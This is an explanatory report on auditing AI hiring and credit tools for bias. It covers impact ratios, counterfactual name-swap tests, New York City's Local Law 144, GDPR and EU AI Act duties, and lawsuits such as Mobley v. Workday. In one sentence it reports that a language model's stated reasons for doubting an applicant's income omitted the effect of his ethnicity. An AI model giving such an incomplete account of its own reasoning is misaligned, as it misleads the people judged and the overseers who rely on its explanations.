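The seventh item in the AI-written rubric did not belong there, and only an audit of records would have caught it, because a system can apply a bad criterion consistently to everyone. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for such an audit, covering how an organisation controls the risk of unequal outcomes and how it decides which harms to deal with first.

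### The impact ratio

Audits of outcomes usually report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the system passes 400 of the men and 280 of the women. The rates are 40% and 28%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80, such as this one, as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is not the legal test of discrimination, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

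If the system instead passes 560 men and 540 women, the ratio is 0.54 ÷ 0.56 = 0.96, which would not prompt an investigation. Suppose an auditor then submits 1,000 files twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The system passes 535 under both names, 25 only under the man's and five only under the woman's. The pass rates are again 56% and 54%, but McNemar's test gives (25 − 5)² ÷ 30 ≈ 13.3, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The system passes otherwise identical files more often under a man's name, and the impact ratio does not reveal this.

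An impact ratio can also reveal a disparity that a name-swap test misses. The imaginary system that shortlisted everyone with five years of unbroken employment passed 60% of men and 40% of women, an impact ratio of 0.67. Swapping names would not change its decisions, because it ignores names. The auditor should next find out whether unbroken employment predicts good work.

The ratio also depends heavily on the overall pass rate. A gap of two percentage points gives a ratio of 0.96 when the rates are 56% and 54%, but 0.50 when they are 4% and 2%. Nor does the ratio reflect sample size. With 25 men and 25 women, rates of 40% and 28% mean that ten men and seven women passed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

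### Real applications with changed names

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used the same applications to compare real outcomes and constructed files. The researchers obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and kept the 801 that had both a CV and recorded interview answers. GPT-3.5 summarised each application and rated from 1 to 5 whether the district should hire the person.

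The impact ratios changed with the pass mark. When only a 5 counted as a pass, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones. At a pass mark of 4, White applicants did best and the sexes were nearly level. At 3, every group was nearly level. The sample was too small to measure these differences precisely. Even precise figures would not have shown whether the model favoured a group or the group had stronger applicants.

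To separate the two explanations, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. They changed the names, titles and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one picked at random from three similar Texas universities. They also removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. On average, the models rated women slightly above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly above White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern remained when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow the EEOC's guidance, removed the interviews, or changed the district to a mostly White one in West Virginia.

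The version published in 2025 covers 11 models. Gaebler and colleagues' *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”* converts the ratings into differences in hiring rates of a few percentage points, which are largest at the highest pass marks. Ratings of the same applicant varied by about half a point between runs, but with so many files the researchers could expect to detect an average difference of a tenth of a point.

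The supplement also shows that an auditor using real outcomes can often determine the result by choosing the pass mark, because almost every model would have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule at some pass mark. Hiding names and pronouns barely changed the impact ratios, and a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex from what remained.

The applications came from one district and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence of how large they would be in a current system. The researchers mainly advise auditing each use separately, with the task and the kind of applicants it will involve. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, adds that a hiring tool may need a different audit from a credit-risk tool.

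### Having models write the test files

An auditor may need weeks to build matched applications by hand, and the employer may have changed its software by the time they are ready. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) propose having language models write the applications. An applicant-tracking system stores the applications an employer receives and often ranks them. A counterfactual test measures how the system would have treated a different person with the same qualifications. All but one of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

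In one audit method, a model first writes CVs with no sign of identity, some of which suit the job and some of which clearly don't. It then rewrites each CV with personal details, such as an age, a long commute or a disability, while keeping the qualifications the same. Software ranks the CVs against the job description, and nine measures compare the rewritten versions with the originals. The unsuitable candidates are useful because, without them, a system could pass the audit by ranking everyone from a certain group higher, including people who can't do the job.

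The researchers tried this on 100 candidates for each of five jobs, with nine sets of personal details. Of 90 results, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. In one of the four, CVs rewritten to describe an older woman with a disability moved by an average of 5.3 places in a ranking of 100. Because the rewriting changed sex, age and disability together, the test can't show which of them mattered.

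The overall flip rate, which is the share of candidates who moved into or out of the top ten, is more reassuring than it should be. It never exceeded 3.2%, well below the 5% limit, but 90 of the 100 candidates for each job started outside the top ten, and most stayed there. Among candidates who started in the top ten, up to 16% lost their place.

A more serious problem is that the software ranked each rewritten CV only against others with the same personal details. If it deducted ten points from every candidate with a disability, their order would stay the same, and only one of the nine measures, the average change in score, would detect the penalty. In a real pool, those candidates compete with everyone else, so an auditor should mix the versions in one ranking.

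Yashwant and colleagues present the results as an illustration, not as a finding about any system in use. They also recommend setting the pass and fail limits before running the test. An auditor who sets them afterwards can choose limits that the system meets.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers from screening candidates for jobs or promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

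The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The audit requirement sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has met it and can keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants. The impact ratio for women is 0.979, but seven of the 17 Native American women pass, which gives them a ratio of 0.789, the only one in the example below 0.80. If one more had passed, their ratio would have been 0.90. The rules also let an auditor exclude any category with less than 2% of the applicants from the impact-ratio calculations, so the audit can omit this ratio. Excluding such small groups avoids false alarms. The summary must still give the group's number of applicants and selection rate, but readers have to calculate the ratio themselves.

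For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for the auditing company Holistic AI, object in *Local Law 144* that this method can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, if 50 of 100 White applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But the top ten scorers could all be White, and an employer who interviewed only those ten would interview no Black applicants.

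The law does not cover many systems. Its rules apply to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that officially gives a model's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight can treat the tool as exempt, even if the recruiter nearly always agrees with the score. Only people who have applied for a specific post count as candidates, so the rules do not cover searching a CV database for people to contact. They also exclude transcription, and a written summary of an interview may not count as the "simplified output" they cover. The law does not require covered tools to be tested for bias by age or disability.

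### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues searched periodically from July 2023 and found 44 reports by early November 2024. These contained 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The low numbers don't prove that most employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the law's definition.

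Slightly over half of the 116 audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. The larger problem was that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. For example, if 45 of 100 women are known to have passed and the men's rate is 50%, the women's ratio is 0.90. But there might also be 40 applicants of unknown sex. If all were women who failed, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If all were women who passed, the rate would be 85 ÷ 140, or 61%, and the ratio would be 1.21.

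Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The 70% figure assumes the worst case for each group in turn, which is unlikely. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Some published audits barely tested the tool. An auditor may use invented data when there are too few real applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random-number generator had produced the scores. Employers may also rely on data that a supplier has pooled from several customers, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.60. Another passes 250 of 500 men and 270 of 500 women. Together they pass 300 of 600 applicants of each sex,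 so both can publish a ratio of 1.00.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks. The department had received only two complaints about these tools, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and identified 17 potential violations where the department had found one.

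The city can infer very little about compliance from two complaints in about two years. An applicant who never receives the notice has no way of knowing there is anything to complain about, so employers who ignore the law most completely are the least likely to attract a complaint.

Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale also told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

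The audit requirement seems not to have changed. In an August 2026 review of employment rules on AI, Cunningham and Witt (2026) identify the Comptroller's findings, rather than an amendment, as the notable development under the law. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. A council bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office with an online complaint portal, which might bring in more complaints than the two already received.

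### What a sound audit needs

New York's rules specify the calculations in detail but, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes, let the auditor decide what access to get, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Those choices largely determine whether the audit is meaningful.

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests. The auditor should therefore test the deployed configuration, which means the model version, the full prompt, the rubric, the pass mark and any search or summary that comes before the verdict. The full prompt matters because adding a company description exposed large race gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. If the employer scores applicants and then ranks the best 20, the auditor has to test both formats. Some technical details don't matter, though. Vohra and Ravikiran got much the same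 results when the models returned their verdicts through a software function instead of as text.

An auditor who finds no gap must also show that the test could have found one. Adding a disparity of known size to the results, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, tests only the statistical analysis. Secretly instructing a copy of the model to favour one group also tests whether the files and questions can expose a preference. The report should state the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect.

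An audit has to measure more than gaps between groups, because a tool that gave every CV a score of 70 would have no gaps and would be useless. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that some apparently unbiased ones relied on superficial keyword matching and could not properly assess a CV. An audit should also include pairs in which one candidate is clearly better qualified, and should submit some files several times to measure how much the results vary between runs. The employer can then see whether a small gap comes from a fair tool or from one that can't tell candidates apart.

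The auditor also needs enough access to investigate any problems they find. Someone who can only submit a CV and read the score may find that the candidate's name affects the score, but can't tell whether the problem arises in the search, the summary or the final verdict. An auditor with access to each step could test the steps separately.

Finally, a certificate goes out of date when the system changes. New York's one-year limit is too long if the provider updates the model a week after the audit. Running a fixed set of test files after every change to the model, prompt, rubric or pass mark is cheaper than repeating the full audit each time. If more verdicts change than would if the same files were rerun on an unchanged system, the employer should commission a new audit before relying on the system again.

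### Cost, confidentiality and paid auditors

When an audit uses constructed files, computing costs less than having people check that the files are realistic and properly matched, and the cost of checking is harder to reduce. If 6% of matched pairs receive different verdicts, an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point gap requires about 4,700 pairs (2.8² × 0.06 ÷ 0.01²), or 9,400 requests to the model. An employer that screens 10,000 applications already makes more requests than that. A small employer could reasonably rely on its supplier's audit of the model and run a smaller test of its own prompt and pass mark, though that test would detect only larger gaps.

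Suppliers object that an auditor would see trade secrets. Gerchick and colleagues describe a compromise in which the auditor runs any test through a remote interface without seeing the model's internal numbers. Applicants' privacy is a better reason for caution, especially in groups as small as 17 people. The auditor can work on the employer's computers and send exact counts for small groups to the regulator instead of publishing them. Keeping the test files secret also helps, because a supplier that knew them could adjust its model to pass.

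The hardest objection to answer is that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. New York bars auditors who helped to build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or supplier, but an auditor who reports bad results may still lose the next contract. One auditor stated in its reports whether tools had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that auditor failed a tool. Every tool may have deserved to pass, or clients with bad results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it.

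Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless. But accountants work to common standards and must reach a formal conclusion. Gerchick and colleagues recommend similar guidelines for these audits, along with a public archive and registration with the regulator before an employer uses a tool. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and having the employer pay a fixed fee.

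Publishing the underlying counts also lets outsiders check the work. Over half of the New York audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the auditor divides by the highest rate. The usual cause was disagreement about which groups to include when finding that rate, which researchers could spot because the figures were public.

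## Legal duties and liability

A published impact ratio provides very little information about any one rejected applicant's case. The applicant is more likely to ask whether a human should have made the decision, why they were rejected, and whom they can sue. The answers depend mostly on where they live. Much of the relevant law is older than language models and covers any software used to evaluate people.

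### Must a human decide?

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

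The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it much harder for a lender to escape the rule by buying a score from another company and having its own staff make the decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

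The Court disagreed. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A score is therefore itself an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA would have made no decision, and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

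The same reasoning plausibly applies to a company that sells scores for job applicants. The court didn't say how often the customer must follow the score. Suppose an employer buys scores for 1,000 applicants. Its recruiters reject 780 of the 800 who score below 60 and interview half of the other 200. A low score almost always leads to rejection, as it did with SCHUFA, but a high score doesn't determine whether the applicant gets an interview. Someone who scored 55 would therefore have a much better argument that the court's reasoning applies than someone who scored 75.

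The employer could reply that its recruiters read all 800 files and happened to agree with the score. The agreement rate can't show whether that is true, and the experiments on biased recommendations give good reason to doubt it. An employer would have much better evidence if its recruiters recorded their own verdicts before seeing the score.

Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. European data protection regulators accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. Some applicants can therefore get a human decision only by asking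 for one after the software has rejected them.

The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or religion. These generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This is a problem for an employer that gives a language model whole CVs, because a line about a temple or a year of medical treatment may affect the score without anyone intending it.

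The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a looser rule. A company can now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, as long as it tells the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. The regulator's test of "meaningful human involvement" now mainly determines who gets these safeguards, rather than whether the employer may automate at all. In the ICO's example, the applicants whom the manager rejected after a glance at a red label would be entitled to ask for a proper review.

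### The AI Act's duties of oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, evaluating staff, assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, marking students and triaging emergency patients. Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

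Neither article requires a human to make every decision, and neither applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date of August 2026 did not change.

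Many existing systems may never come under the duties. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the supplier first sold that type and model, so an employer could install a 2026 product in 2028 and still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

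This exemption has limited value for products built on language models, because they seldom stay the same for long. Replacing the underlying model with a newer version can change verdicts considerably, as it did in Sunkavalli's test of essay marking, so it would be hard to accept a supplier's argument that the product's design was unchanged.

The 2026 amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. Employers and suppliers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct discrimination and where synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. Missing data on race and sex weakened most of the audits published in New York, and European employers now have less justification for the same gap. However, the amendment permits employers to do this testing but does not require it.

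### Can the applicant learn why?

Applicants who accept being judged by software may still want to know how it judged them. In the EU's leading case on this, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, but an Austrian court saw clear signs that this contradicted the assessment the company had actually used.

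The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person who faces an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a formula or a description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that a company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't exempt all trade secrets from this right.

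The reasons a language model writes are usually concise and easy to understand, but they may not describe what the model "actually applied". Claude Sonnet 4's reasons for doubting the janitor's income were clear, but they left out the effect of his ethnicity. Similarly, the Austrian customer received an understandable account that did not match the real assessment.

An employer can give a more reliable explanation by testing the model's stated reason before sending it to the candidate. Suppose the model rejects a backend engineer, giving a lack of automated testing as the reason. The employer adds a line about testing to the CV and runs each version 20 times to allow for run-to-run variation. If the model shortlists the original twice and the new version 17 times, the employer can truthfully tell the engineer that evidence of testing would probably have changed the result. If it shortlists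 the original twice and the new version three times, the engineer was rejected for some other reason.

The person must also be able to understand which of their data the company used. A language model processes everything in the prompt, so an employer that submits the whole CV can't safely claim that the applicant's hobbies had no effect on the result. An employer that submits only the parts needed to apply the rubric has less to explain. The Court also ruled that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

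This right covers only decisions that count as solely automated, so an employer whose recruiters actually make the decisions owes no such explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of that gap. Agent Liability EU's guide for companies, *EU AI Act Article 86*, points out that the article also applies when a human takes the decision on the basis of the system's output, and that the organisation using the system must provide the explanation. The person can ask about the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

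A model's stated reasons can't explain that role, because a model given one CV has no information about the employer's pass mark, whether a search tool had already removed better candidates, or whether a recruiter opened the file. The employer has to get this from its own records. The wording "main elements" may be easier to satisfy than "actually applied", since an employer could argue that its official criteria are the main elements.

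Article 86 may also be of limited use today. The 2026 amendment did not postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. An employer could argue that until then there is no high-risk system to explain. It could also rely on the exemption for systems already on the market, which covers the whole Act apart from its bans on certain uses. An applicant who invokes Article 86 now should expect both objections and would be wise to cite the GDPR too.

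The United States has no general right of this kind. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but employers can usually reject applicants without giving any.

### Suing the software supplier

An applicant who believes they have suffered discrimination can sue the employer, which remains responsible for the tools it uses. But someone rejected by 100 employers would need 100 lawsuits, each with very little evidence. To avoid this problem, the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American case on AI hiring, sued the company that supplied the software to all the employers. The claims do not depend on whether that software contains a language model.

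Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. HR Dive reports that he has applied for over 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruiting tools, and that all of them rejected him. Some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that software had made them. He sued in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

Federal discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. The court dismissed the first version of the complaint, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed an amended version to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Under this theory, employers used to reject unsuitable candidates themselves, and those who delegate this task to Workday's software make Workday their agent for it. The theory would not cover a company that only sold employers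 spreadsheet software.

In May 2025 the judge let the age claim against Workday proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. About 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's software, according to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many the AI tools rejected, because employers also use the software to record their own decisions.

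The plaintiffs later added three people to the case, along with claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday asked the court to dismiss those claims, partly because many of the applicants live outside California. Judge Lin refused on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. The judge also held that a supplier is directly liable under the California law for what it does on an employer's behalf, so applicants would not have to prove first that Workday's customers broke the law.

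The ruling also allowed one plaintiff's disability claim to proceed. The plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the tools can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. The judge dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the court had not given permission to add it. For the same reason, the judge struck out a claim that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the tools in its own hiring.

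Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, report that on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the data from its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, so legal privilege protected it. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that on 6 July Judge Lin refused to let Workday make an early appeal on whether job applicants can bring claims about unequal outcomes under federal age discrimination law, which left the case in the trial court.

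None of these rulings established that the tools discriminated. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that on a motion to dismiss, the court asks whether the plaintiff would have a claim if everything in the complaint were true. Workday denies the allegations and says that its customers control their own hiring, that its tools look only at job qualifications, and that it tests the tools rigorously. Because the tests are privileged, the plaintiffs can't use them to check that last claim and may have to produce their own evidence from applicants' records. A supplier that wants to use such tests in its defence will generally have to disclose them.

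The agent theory would be harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model. Workday allegedly screens, scores and rejects applicants through a product made for hiring. OpenAI or Anthropic may supply only the model that answers a prompt, while the employer or another company writes the rubric and sets the pass mark. The developer therefore looks less like an agent, even if the way it trained the model caused the bias, and the company that builds the hiring product is the more natural defendant.

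### Treating the score as a consumer report

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* are challenging software that rates how well applicants match a job. They claim that its "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs credit files and background checks (ZwillGen, *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA*, 2026). This claim does not require proof of discrimination. The software allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reviews their applications (Akin, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026).

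The argument is plausible because the Act's definition of a consumer report covers a reporting agency's communications about a person's character as well as their debts, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* notes. According to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), the plaintiffs say the score takes account of "hireability", similarity to the company's culture, and comparisons with high-performing staff. The law firm argues that the claim gets stronger the more a tool judges a person's qualities rather than organising facts such as dates of employment. On that view, the Act is more likely to apply to a language model that rates applicants' integrity than to one that checks whether they hold a licence.

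If the plaintiffs are right, applicants would gain rights that discrimination law doesn't give them. An employer would have to notify an applicant before rejecting them because of the score, wait a reasonable time, and send a second notice with the rejection. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) adds that the supplier would need employers to certify that they comply. Applicants could also dispute inaccurate information, which would work well for a missing licence or a wrong date. It is less clear how they would disprove a judgement about their personality, such as that they are an introvert.

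Eightfold's main defence is that it isn't a reporting agency. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises its argument that employers build the software into their own systems and use it internally to analyse information that applicants provided. Eightfold has also denied scraping social media. The source of the data matters because a supplier that gathers information about an applicant from elsewhere and passes on a rating resembles a background-check company, while software that only reads the submitted CV looks more like the employer's own tool. An employer that pastes CVs into a general chatbot is even further from what the Act describes.

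### Unequal outcomes in federal and state law

Most claims against Workday concern unequal outcomes, which American lawyers call disparate impact. The applicant must show that a particular practice selects one group less often. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If a rule requiring five years of unbroken employment excluded more women than men, for example, the employer would have to show why unbroken employment matters. Even if it did, the women could win by showing that the employer had refused to adopt an equally good test with a smaller gap between men and women.

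The federal government has largely stopped supporting such claims. In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief in favour of Mobley's theory, but in April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The executive order can't repeal the statutes, so people can still sue, as the Workday plaintiffs are doing.

Colorado's AI law of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, including through unequal outcomes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* describes xAI's argument that the law compels speech and builds the state's ideology into private AI systems. The Justice Department joined the suit in 2026, its first intervention as a plaintiff against a state AI law. On 27 April the court suspended enforcement, after all sides pointed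 out that the legislature might replace or amend the law before it took effect on 30 June. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable guide to what an applicant in Colorado can now demand.

Other states have kept or extended liability for unequal outcomes. New Jersey, for example, adopted detailed rules on it in December 2025. The table compares the main measures in Illinois, California and Colorado.

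| Measure | Status | What it offers an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI, and a claim if its use has a discriminatory effect |
| California, civil rights regulations | In force since 1 October 2025 | A discrimination claim that can cover the employer's agents, and records kept for four years |
| California, privacy regulations | Companies must comply from 1 January 2027 | Notice and information about the system's logic, with a right to opt out in some cases |
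| Colorado, AI law of 2024 | Enforcement suspended on 27 April 2026 | As passed: reasons, correction of errors and, where feasible, an appeal to a human |

The Illinois and California civil rights rules are the most useful to applicants who want compensation, because they let applicants bring a claim themselves. By contrast, only the state's attorney general could have enforced the 2024 Colorado law. California's civil rights regulations make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to the employer's defence. An employer could find it harder to explain why it never tested its system than to explain a test that revealed a small gap.

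California's privacy regulations apply to larger businesses and mainly concern systems that replace human decisions. A decision falls outside the regulations only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. This test is close to the British one, so an employer that hires in both places could design one review process to meet both tests.

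### What the model suppliers require

Employers that use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models also agree to the supplier's usage policy. OpenAI's policy, revised in October 2025, forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit, housing and education without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 treats CV screening and other hiring decisions as high-risk uses, for which a qualified professional must review the output before it becomes final and the customer must disclose the use of AI. These requirements apply only to output that reaches consumers, so a tool whose scores only recruiters see may fall outside them.

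These policies are terms of a contract between the supplier and its customer. The supplier can suspend an employer that breaks them, but only if it finds out. It may be able to see that an employer sent 10,000 CVs through its model in an afternoon, but not whether a recruiter then read them or clicked "reject" on the whole batch. Neither policy specifies how long a review must take or how often the reviewer should disagree with the model, so a customer could claim to comply even if the ICO would not consider its review meaningful.

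A rejected applicant is not a party to the contract between the employer and the model's supplier, and usually can't enforce it. The applicant may not know which model the employer used. In a lawsuit, a breach of the contract might help show that the employer ignored a risk the supplier had warned about, but the applicant would still need a claim under discrimination or privacy law. If the employer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the supplier has no account to suspend.
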